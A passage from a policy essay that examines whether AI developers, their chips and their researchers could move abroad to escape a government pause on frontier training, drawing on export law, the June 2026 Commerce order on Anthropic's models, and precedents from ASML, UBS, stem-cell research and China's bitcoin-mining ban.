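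The threat was believable because it concerned ASML's future growth. Abandoning its existing factories would have been very expensive, but ASML had not yet built the next ones. It also had ordinary commercial reasons to build them abroad. In *The Netherlands to invest euro 2.5 billion to strengthen business climate* (2024), the Dutch government itself said that businesses around Eindhoven were running short of staff, space and energy. A company in that position might expand abroad even if it had no quarrel with the government, so ministers had less reason to suspect a bluff.

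The concession was also easy to make. Better transport and more housing would help the region even if ASML left. Ministers spent money but kept most of their rules, and the package as announced didn't relax immigration policy. A government under pressure over a pause could similarly pay for data centres that run existing models, but a developer that wants to train its next model may not accept that as a substitute.

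### UBS and Swiss capital rules

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, took over Credit Suisse when it collapsed in 2023. The combined bank's balance sheet is about twice the size of the Swiss economy, and the government wants to make sure taxpayers never have to rescue it. In June 2025 the government proposed that UBS hold enough capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, to cover the full value of its foreign subsidiaries. UBS would have needed about $26 billion more capital.

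UBS said it wanted to stay in Switzerland, and others made the threat on its behalf. Cevian, an investor with 1.4 per cent of the shares, told the Financial Times that it saw "no other realistic option but to leave" if the proposals went ahead. The New York Post reported that UBS officials had discussed a move with the Trump administration. The Daily Upside's *Self-Help or Self-Sabotage?* describes both reports and adds that many people in Switzerland saw the talk of leaving as a negotiating tactic. Swiss media reported a similar threat from UBS in 2009, over the rules that followed the financial crisis, but the bank stayed.

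The government later softened its proposal. In September 2025 it proposed phasing in the capital requirement over seven years (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council launches consultation on the capitalisation of foreign participations*, 2025). In April 2026 it eased the rules on software and on deferred tax assets, which are future tax savings that a bank counts among its assets. Under the revised package UBS would need about $20 billion more capital. But the government kept its main demand, according to Business Day's *Switzerland softens proposed UBS capital rules but keeps key demand* (2026), and warned that it might tighten the rules on deferred tax assets again if parliament weakened that demand too much.

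Parliament has moved only slightly. In September 2026 the upper house voted to make UBS cover 90 per cent of the value of its foreign subsidiaries, against about 60 per cent now. UBS's chairman, Colm Kelleher, publicly acknowledged that month that the bank could reconsider its Swiss base. On 24 November a lower-house committee backed the 90 per cent rule by 13 votes to 12, Reuters' *Schweizer Parlamentsausschuss fordert dickere UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026) reports. The committee also asked the government to examine another way of valuing the subsidiaries, which might reduce the amount required. The full house plans to debate the bill on 16 December, according to *UBS Aktie vor dem Showdown im Nationalrat* on the German share site aktiencheck.de.

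The costs of leaving may explain why talk of it has achieved so little. Swissinfo's *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?*, a reprint from the Financial Times, cites an estimate by Morgan Stanley analysts that Switzerland could charge an exit tax of up to $10 billion. UBS puts the extra capital the 90 per cent rule requires at $16 billion, but analysts expect a shortfall of only $6–8 billion because the parent bank already holds more capital than it has to.

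These sums aren't directly comparable, because money paid in exit tax is gone for good, while shareholders still own the extra capital even though the bank can't pay it out to them. Suppose that tying up each dollar costs them 5 cents a year. An $8 billion shortfall would then cost $400 million a year, which would take 25 years to add up to a $10 billion tax. Even on UBS's own figure, it would take more than 12 years. This comparison leaves out growth that UBS might have to give up, which the Morgan Stanley analysts consider a serious constraint.

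Moving might not free UBS from strict rules either. If it went to the United States, its large Swiss business would become a foreign subsidiary, and Switzerland would probably require that business to hold more capital. Some customers might also leave. One UBS adviser told Bilanz (*Lex UBS*, 2026) that his biggest clients didn't want to deal with a foreign bank, though none had withdrawn money. UBS could avoid the exit tax if a smaller foreign bank took it over and UBS's shareholders owned most of the combined company. But UBS would have to find a smaller bank willing to merge and perhaps to give up control. A senior employee told the Financial Times that the bank would most likely stay and adapt.

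UBS hasn't moved and intends to present its options in February 2027. If the new rules pass and it leaves, the calculations above will have left out something important, but if it stays, the Swiss government will have kept most of a rule that the bank's investors called unworkable.

Switzerland also has less to fear from losing UBS than the bank's size suggests. It would lose jobs and tax revenue, but it would also be rid of some of the risk that the rules are meant to contain. A government that paused frontier AI couldn't count on the same reduction in risk if a developer left, because a dangerous model trained abroad could still do harm at home.

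## Whether AI companies, chips and researchers could move abroad

A government might be able to stop an AI developer from leaving, even if the developer would gain by moving. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US president could easily block a departure and probably would, so AI companies can't use relocation as leverage.

The essay, from a non-profit that studies AI safety, considers a company that wants to escape American influence altogether. Such a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, because anything it left behind, including a contract with an American cloud company, would give the government a hold over it. The argument has four premises:

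1. The government would notice a departure in time to act.
2. The president could block it under existing law, without asking Congress.
3. A company that left without its chips, money and model weights would fall behind its rivals.
4. Officials and the public would want to stop it.

A paused developer might settle for partial independence, keeping its headquarters, customers and most of its chips in America and training only its next model abroad. The argument is weaker against this kind of move.

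The first premise is the hardest to dispute. Smugglers often move AI chips in batches of a few thousand, while Redwood Research thinks a frontier company would have to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of staff would have to know about the plan. Banks, shipping companies and cloud providers would face prosecution if they helped, so the company would have to do nearly everything itself. But American technology companies already openly order chips for sites in other countries. If a frontier company did the same with its next chips, officials would know about the order but might not see it as the start of a move abroad.

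### What American law lets a president block

Two bodies of law matter most. The first is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether a company needs a licence depends on what it sends, where and to whom. Shipping its own chips to its own building abroad counts as an export, even if the company sells nothing.

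The regulations also cover some goods made outside the United States with American equipment or software. This matters because factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips. In 2020 the American government used such a rule to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei. It could do the same to a developer that had moved abroad.

The president can tighten the export rules for AI chips without a vote in Congress. He might have to, because the existing licence requirements are aimed mainly at China and other countries that the US government is concerned about. After the administration dropped a broader rule in May 2025, companies could send advanced chips to most close allies without a licence.

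The second law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions. Once a president has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can use it to freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A company that moved abroad would have to pay foreign landlords, electricity suppliers and banks, so the government could obstruct it by blocking those payments, even if no chips left the United States. Breaking either law can lead to prison.

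In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA doesn't allow the president to impose tariffs. Redwood Research argues that the ruling doesn't rule out using IEEPA to stop a company from leaving, because that would be a prohibition, whereas tariffs are taxes. This is persuasive, since IEEPA explicitly mentions blocking transactions and never mentions tariffs. But an amendment to IEEPA could still prevent the president from using it this way. The amendment bars controls on "informational materials", including books and films, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it arguable that an AI model and its outputs belong in that category too.

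The table gives a rough view of how far each law reaches.

| What the company would move | EAR | IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Strong power, though the president might have to extend the licence rules to allies | Could block the foreign contracts needed to ship and house them |
| Money | Little power | Strong power once the president declares an emergency |
| Model weights | Probably covered, but with no list entry in force | Doubtful if weights are informational materials |
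| Staff | Covers controlled technology that they share with foreigners | No general power to stop them leaving |

The rules on sending model weights abroad are the least settled. In January 2025, the Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it. Sending weights abroad is therefore arguably legal at present. However, the Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence by sending it a private "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

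A company could also publish its weights for anyone to download, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) generally exempt software that is already widely available. But its competitors would then have the model too.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Reddie, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reports that a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive had passed the finding to officials.

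Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said that the weaknesses the company had been shown were minor and that other public models could find them too. A senior government official said that the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns had damaged trust, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

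On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review. The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

The order's legal basis was weak. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two provisions that Commerce cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country.

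The Commerce Department also published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, saying that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the software's technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. But in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible, though the facts unclear.

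Most of these doubts concern remote access, so they would help a departing company less. A developer that copied its weights to a server in another country would be sending something across a border, which is much closer to an ordinary export. According to Harvard Law Review, giving a foreigner access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. One doubt still applies, because the EAR defines "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and according to Mondaq the letter never identified such an item.

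The episode supports the second premise in practice. A cabinet secretary made Anthropic, a leading developer, withdraw its best models in an evening, without a new law or a public hearing. Anthropic obeyed while openly disagreeing. One of its customers sued over the order 11 days later, and Commerce lifted the controls within a week of the lawsuit. A company trying to leave might eventually win in court, but it could lose months of work while it waited.

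On the other hand, Anthropic wasn't trying to leave. Nobody froze its money or stopped a shipment of chips, so the order didn't test the powers that matter most when a company tries to move abroad. The order also didn't last long. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. But Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards before the reversal, so officials may have got what they wanted.

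Lawfare reports that using export controls also reduced trust among foreign users, and describes a Japanese developer, Sakana, advertising frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". A government that used export controls to enforce a pause would have to accept more lost trust and more competition of this kind, although it might care less about foreign sales during an emergency.

### Where the chips are

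The third premise depends largely on compute. Redwood Research says that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States, but it found no good estimate for each frontier company.

The best public estimate of the wider distribution of AI computing power is somewhat old. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) examined 500 large AI computing clusters and found that in March 2025 about 75 per cent of their combined performance was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, leaving about 10 per cent in the rest of the world. These shares are rough because the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of global capacity and Chinese owners tend to be secretive. They still suggest that a developer would have had trouble finding a large amount of unused compute outside both countries.

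However, much of the present hardware will be out of date in a few years. If a pause lasts that long, where the next generation of chips is installed will matter more, and companies are building some large sites abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data centre project in Abu Dhabi with local and American partners, as part of a planned five-gigawatt campus.

Sites like this depend on American permission. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors if they met security and reporting requirements. The US government could refuse later batches or replacement parts if the buyers let an American developer use the site to avoid a pause. It would be harder to recover chips that were already running.

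Redwood Research's figure of millions of chips is also less relevant to a partial move. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and 35,000 falls within that range. A developer would need more chips for experiments before the training run. But a foreign site far too small to replace a company's whole operation might still be large enough to break the pause.

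A company could instead move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting data centres in the United States. This could help it escape American taxes or some company law, but it wouldn't help with a pause, because the training would still take place in the United States under the same limit. It would be more useful for a paused developer to remain an American company and rent data centres abroad. Whether that is lawful would depend on how the pause treats American companies' activities overseas.

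### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Developers also sign contracts for compute years in advance. Anthropic's filings before it listed its shares show that by 10 November 2026 it had agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due within a year of 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

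The table lists the largest contracts with named suppliers. It combines figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic end the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
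| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches it |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
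| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | $34.9 billion can lapse if Lambda fails to secure a site; otherwise only for a breach or missed deadlines |

Some of the money isn't firmly committed. Infobae reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total in the 2 November version was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. The remainder, roughly three-quarters, is close to the share Reuters estimated in September. According to that estimate, cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, about 80 per cent of at least $518 billion was either impossible to cancel or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

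These sums limit what Anthropic can spend on a second site, but they aren't a cost of leaving if it owes Google the same amount whether it trains in Texas or in Norway. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, which is slightly less than the payments due over the next 12 months. It also had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and then raised $81 billion by selling shares. It could spend these reserves on foreign chips, but it would still be paying for American ones.

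A pause would make those American chips less useful. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, and at most 27 per cent on serving customers. Customers have wanted more than the company could supply, so it could sell some of the capacity that a pause freed, but it would still be paying for any it couldn't sell. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to want a pause lifted and a weaker reason to move abroad.

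Anthropic's computing contracts don't necessarily tie it to the United States, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft all run data centres abroad. If a supplier agreed to provide the capacity there, an existing contract could even make a move cheaper. But the suppliers would still have to obey American export law. At least some of the hardware is also meant for American sites. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an article on an investment site, mentions reports that leased chips would go to data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

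### Gradual and early departures

A company could avoid a confrontation by leaving slowly. It might build each new data centre abroad and open a foreign research office, then let its American operation shrink. Redwood Research argues that this would also provoke a substantial reaction, and that the company would still struggle to cut its ties to American banks and cloud providers. The Biden administration's rule would have required companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States, but the next administration dropped it. Without that rule, officials have no obvious threshold for deciding when expansion abroad has become a departure. Redwood's argument is therefore weaker for a company that moves only part of its operations, keeping its headquarters in California but putting its largest training site in the Gulf.

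Companies might also leave early if they expected controls. In the earlier example, a developer with a half-built foreign site could finish the move in six months for $5 billion. During a 60-month pause, it would then gain 54 months of frontier work worth $2 billion a month, or $103 billion after subtracting the cost of finishing the move. Suppose the half-built site costs $15 billion and has no other use, and the government would certainly block any company that waited for the pause before starting to build. The site is then worth building if the company sees more than about a 15 per cent chance of such a pause, provided that the government lets it use what it has already built. A real site could also serve ordinary customers, so a lower chance would be enough.

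A government could discourage such preparation by attaching conditions to chip licences before it announces a pause.

### Whether officials would use these powers

For its fourth premise, Redwood Research cites wide agreement in Washington that the United States must stay ahead in AI. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called dominance in AI a national security imperative, and the Biden administration had used similar language about chips. Redwood Research suggests that a frontier company's departure would cause alarm comparable to the defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin moving to Canada. The United States might not accept even a move to an allied country, since it has pressed allies before over chip controls, Iran sanctions and bank secrecy.

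Critics answer that the same government has been letting American technology go abroad. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China for a quarter of the revenue. If he would allow the sale of advanced chips to America's main rival, he might also let an AI company leave.

Redwood Research sees three differences between chip exports and an AI developer's move abroad. Chip exports earn money for American companies, while a departing developer takes its profits elsewhere. Officials can justify exports as a way of making other countries depend on American technology. They can also halt exports later more easily than they can bring a company back.

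These are good reasons to expect a president to keep a company's headquarters in the country, but weaker reasons to expect a president to stop a partial move. If an American developer trained its models in Abu Dhabi on American chips, Nvidia would still get its sale and the developer would still pay American taxes. The interests that favour chip exports would probably favour such a project too, so a president who wanted to prevent it would have to put the pause ahead of those interests.

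The powers are also discretionary, so much depends on who imposed the pause. A president who had ordered it over a safety emergency would have strong reason to stop companies from leaving. If Congress had passed it over his objections, he could decline to issue new export rules and let companies leave, unless the statute required him to act. If a single state had imposed the pause, federal export law would not stop a company from moving to another state.

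Redwood Research's conclusion is therefore most convincing for a sudden, complete departure that the president opposes. A threat to put the next training site in a friendly country is more plausible, and easier to carry out because the company would not have to leave. ASML's threat similarly concerned future factories.

### What people can take with them

Researchers are much harder to keep in the country than chips. The American government has no general power to stop its citizens from taking jobs abroad, and foreign researchers can go home. California, where most American frontier developers have their headquarters, doesn't enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor.

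Export law can still restrict researchers after they leave, and they may commit a crime if they give a foreign employer controlled technology. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department went further and required American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they lived, to obtain a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rules. A government could write a similar rule for frontier training, although it would be difficult to enforce against people who never intended to come back.

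Redwood Research doubts that researchers' knowledge alone would be enough to catch up with American developers. It may be right about a small group without chips, but during a pause, when American developers would not be advancing, a foreign company that already had chips might need only the researchers. The Paris company Mistral, founded in 2023 by three former researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta, was selling competitive models within a year. All three founders are French, though, so they were partly building a company at home.

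### Stem-cell scientists after 2001

Stem-cell science offers the closest precedent for how researchers respond to an American limit on their work. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, but a few left anyway, including Roger Pedersen, a prominent researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who moved to Cambridge in England that year.

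Levine (2006), in *Research Policy and the Mobility of US Stem Cell Scientists*, compared the job offers that American stem-cell scientists received with those of other biomedical scientists. The stem-cell scientists were more likely to have had offers from abroad. This shows that foreign institutions saw an opportunity to recruit them, but many people who receive an offer stay. Stem-cell research was also a fashionable young field, so its members might have attracted more offers regardless of US research policy.

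Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect on research instead. They counted how often later papers by American and foreign authors cited important early work on embryonic stem cells, and compared the trend with citations to work in other fields. After the policy, American output was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery came mainly from scientists at elite American universities and those who worked with foreign partners.

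Many American stem-cell scientists continued their work without emigrating. They looked for other funding, which became more plentiful after California's voters approved $3 billion for the research in 2004, or they collaborated with people in countries with looser rules. Researchers under an AI pause might similarly advise foreign laboratories or publish with colleagues abroad, unless the pause covered such work.

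The comparison with stem-cell research is imperfect. A legal ban on frontier training would be much stricter than a cut in federal funding, so it would give researchers more reason to leave. But a stem-cell scientist can do important work in a modest laboratory, while training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so moving to a country without them would achieve little. Researchers who study how to get more from less compute can work with fewer chips, and they are the people Barnett would most want to track. The stem-cell studies also relied on published papers, which are a poor guide to an industry that keeps much of its research secret.

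### Inventors and taxes

Economists have better data on how scientists respond to taxes. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Moretti and Wilson (2017) used patent records from 1977 to 2010 to track moves between American states by scientists in the top 5 per cent by number of patents. When the share of income these scientists could keep after tax rose by 1 per cent in one state relative to another, the number moving from the second state to the first each year eventually rose by about 1.8 per cent. The response to corporate taxes was similar, at 1.9 per cent, presumably because employers moved and took jobs with them.

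*Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) used American and European patent data to track moves between countries by the top 1 per cent of inventors, ranked by how often later patents cited their work. It compared their responses to changes in top tax rates with those of less successful inventors, whose earnings were less likely to be taxed at the top rate.

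If a country raises its top tax rate from 40 to 46 per cent, high earners keep 54 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, a 10 per cent cut. The estimates in "Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors" imply that a country with 1,000 native and 1,000 foreign superstar inventors would then lose about 3 of the natives and 100 of the foreigners. Inventors at multinational companies responded more strongly, perhaps because they could transfer to another office. Inventors were less sensitive to a country's taxes if their employer did more of its research there.

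A pause would affect researchers' work more than their salaries, so nobody can use these figures to predict how many would leave. Some researchers would welcome a pause, while others joined the industry to build the most capable systems and might move abroad to continue. The studies are better evidence of who would leave first. Foreigners appear far more willing to move than natives, and researchers at a company with a large office abroad can leave its American laboratory and still work for the company.

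### Where AI researchers are moving

The large difference between natives and foreigners matters because American AI research depends heavily on people from other countries. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) examined researchers with papers accepted at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent took their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

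Few of the Chinese researchers seem to have gone home so far. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions six years later. They stayed through a pandemic and a period of bad relations between the two governments, but they also had access to the world's best-funded laboratories, which a pause would partly take away.

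Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, including an 80 per cent fall in the latest year. There was no pause during this period, so immigration policy and better jobs elsewhere are more likely causes. The figure covers only arrivals, and the country could still be keeping most of the researchers it already has.

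The June order gave foreign researchers a new reason for concern. As written, it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two best models, and Commerce took two weeks to exempt them for one of the two. A government that wanted foreign researchers to stay during a pause would have to avoid treating them as a security risk, which could be difficult if it was also using export controls to keep model weights and chips in the country.

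A company that can't move could still warn ministers that its researchers will move abroad. The warning may be sincere, but it gives the company less leverage than a threat to relocate, because the company doesn't control where its staff go and, if they join a foreign rival, it suffers before the government does.

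## When restricted work moves to other countries

A government that hears warnings about AI work moving abroad needs to know what it could lose. On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. He wanted to keep the jobs in America and said that China would otherwise "take all of them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). Losing jobs and falling behind China are different problems, and a pause adds a third, because the dangerous work might continue in another country.

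### Three separate claims

People who warn that a pause will drive AI development abroad may mean any of these:

1. Economic loss: a company leaves, and the home country loses its jobs, tax payments and investment.
2. Displacement: the restricted work grows elsewhere because of the pause, so the pause fails in its purpose.
3. Foreign rivalry: a competitor abroad keeps advancing, as it would have done anyway, and overtakes the paused country.

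Corporate relocation, the displacement of restricted work, and progress by foreign developers can each happen without the others. A developer that moved its headquarters to London but gave up frontier training would take tax revenue with it but would not displace any dangerous work. A firm in the Gulf could hire researchers from paused American developers and buy the chips they no longer needed, which would displace work even if no American company had left. Chinese developers can advance whether or not anybody moves.

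A government that has adopted a pause has presumably already accepted the economic loss. Suppose ministers expect the pause to cost $100 billion and value the reduction in danger at $150 billion. A company that repeats the $100 billion figure tells them nothing new. But if it convinces them that half of the danger removed by the pause would reappear abroad, the benefit falls to $75 billion and the pause no longer looks worthwhile. This argument can therefore sway officials who care little about the company's profits, including those who most wanted the pause.

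A developer that warns that restricted work will move abroad may also be describing its own plans, which ministers can try to change or block. When it warns about a Chinese competitor, it is making a forecast rather than a threat, because it does not control what the competitor does. Keeping the developer at home would prevent the economic loss from relocation but would not slow the competitor.

Some supporters of strict limits use the same arguments. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, opposes a US-only ban on new data centres. In the group's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would build in countries such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) while China carried on, and they call the ban unilateral disarmament. They prefer agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. They also expect companies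 in the United States to respond by improving their algorithms, which Barnett's design tries to prevent.

### Would the rival have advanced anyway?

Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries. He now says developers must slow down, but only as far as they can while still leading China, according to Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026). Kitson (2026), relaying CNBC in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, similarly suggested that the June order on Anthropic's models might help Chinese developers.

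In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win this race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri identifies three assumptions behind it: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer despite the dangers of hurried development.

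Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is that Chinese models caught up quickly. On a popular site where users vote between chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. However, votes can make two models look close when one is much better at difficult work, and these figures are almost two years old.

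On the second assumption, Abiri points out that Chinese developers are regulated too. Since 2023 they have had to pass security assessments before releasing a chatbot to the public, and Baidu waited about six months for approval of its chatbot. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules can speed up innovation, but the evidence for this is uneven. Abiri presents one survey as early data on AI regulation, but its questions to investors were about digital assets. The argument also gives little support to a pause, which is meant to slow developers down.

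Abiri's point about short leads can support arguments both for and against a pause. If a lead lasts only months, a country gains little by giving up safety to extend it, but it would also lose that lead soon after pausing. Abiri answers that being first brings little security, because rivals soon acquire the same dangerous capabilities and everybody lives with the risks. This argument is more persuasive for weapons that spread easily, such as tools for cyberattacks, than for a system powerful enough to give its first owner a decisive advantage.

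Chinese developers also might not advance at the same rate if American ones stopped. Leahy and Alfour write that China has used public access to American models to make its own versions nearly as strong. If so, an American pause would give Chinese developers less to copy, and they might slow down. But they could also attract customers who wanted newer models, and perhaps some researchers, and only the growth that resulted from these gains would count as displacement.

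### The displacement rate

Economists who study climate policy call displacement "leakage". They measure it by dividing the increase abroad that a restriction causes by the reduction at home. If a rule cuts an activity by 100 units at home and causes 30 more units abroad, the displacement rate is 30 per cent. Foreign growth that would have happened anyway does not count.

A factory can close in one country and open in another, but work can also shift abroad without anybody moving. When one country burns less oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Similarly, if a pause led American developers to order fewer AI chips, foreign buyers might get theirs sooner or more cheaply, unless export controls stopped the sale.

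Estimates of carbon leakage, the share of a country's emissions cuts that is offset by increases abroad, are mostly low. Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 25 studies, mainly economic simulations, and found average leakage of 14 per cent for climate policies without a tax on imported carbon. Most estimates were between 5 and 25 per cent. Studies of what companies did have often found even less. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had pushed manufacturing emissions abroad. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) also found none when they tracked where multinational companies produced their emissions between 2007 and 2014. However, permits were cheap for much of that period, and the EU gave many of them away to industries exposed to foreign competition.

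Some studies do find displacement. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) estimated that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, increased the carbon contained in their imports from countries without targets by about 8 per cent. Hanna (2010) found that American multinationals subject to stricter air-quality rules raised their foreign output by 9 per cent. Both figures measure the increase relative to earlier foreign activity, so they don't measure how much of the reduction at home moved abroad.

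In a 2017 review, Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness, as Abiri notes. The losses were clearest in industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily, but they were small compared with other influences on where companies invest, such as labour costs and access to customers.

Some activities can move more easily than average. In 2009 the United States cut the permitted level of lead in the air by 90 percent. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) found that recycling of old car batteries then grew in Mexico, and that more babies near the Mexican plants had a low birth weight. Trucks could carry the batteries across the border to plants that were already operating.

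The low estimates of carbon leakage are not a safe guide to how much AI work would move abroad, because a pause would forbid the work instead of making it slightly more expensive.

### When a single training run is enough

If 30 per cent of the emissions that a carbon policy cuts move to other countries, the policy keeps 70 per cent of its benefit, because each tonne of carbon dioxide adds the same damage wherever a factory emits it.

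Frontier training might be different, because one sufficiently large training run could produce a model capable of causing a catastrophe. If the 30 units of compute that moved abroad are enough for that run, the pause only delays it. A run that takes 12 weeks with 100 units would take 40 weeks with 30, a delay of 28 weeks, or less if developers found more efficient methods in the meantime.

The reality may be somewhere between these cases, with each run having some chance of causing disaster. The table compares 100 runs with 30, assuming that every run has the same chance of disaster, independent of the others.

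| Chance of disaster per run | Total risk with 100 runs | Total risk with 30 runs | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.3% | 70% |
| 1% | 63% | 26% | 59% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 96% | 4% |

The result is the same as for carbon if each run is nearly safe. But if each run is very dangerous, preventing 70 of them hardly helps, because the remaining 30 will almost certainly include a disaster.

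A threshold can also help a pause to succeed. Suppose a dangerous run needs 20 units of compute in one place, but the 30 units that moved abroad are spread across ten sites of 3 units each. No dangerous run can then take place, at least until developers learn to train across the sites. A government running a pause should therefore worry more about the largest cluster abroad than about the total compute there.

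The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Researchers might develop better safety methods during those 28 weeks, or governments might negotiate an agreement that covered the foreign site. If neither happened, the home country would have suffered the losses from the pause and then faced the same danger from a developer it had less power to inspect.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

China's ban on bitcoin mining in 2021 is a well-documented case of a government forbidding a type of computing. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to a shared record, and the winner receives new coins. In May 2021 a committee of China's cabinet called for a crackdown, citing financial risks, and over the following weeks several provinces ordered mines to shut down.

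The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, estimated where the mining took place.

| Share of global bitcoin mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |

The Bitcoin network's total computing power fell by about half between mid-May and early July 2021, but returned to its earlier level by December. Taken at face value, this implies a displacement rate of about 100 per cent within seven months, since growth elsewhere had made up for China's losses. The rate caused by the ban was probably lower, because Bitcoin's price reached a record in November and some of the new foreign machines would have started up even without the ban.

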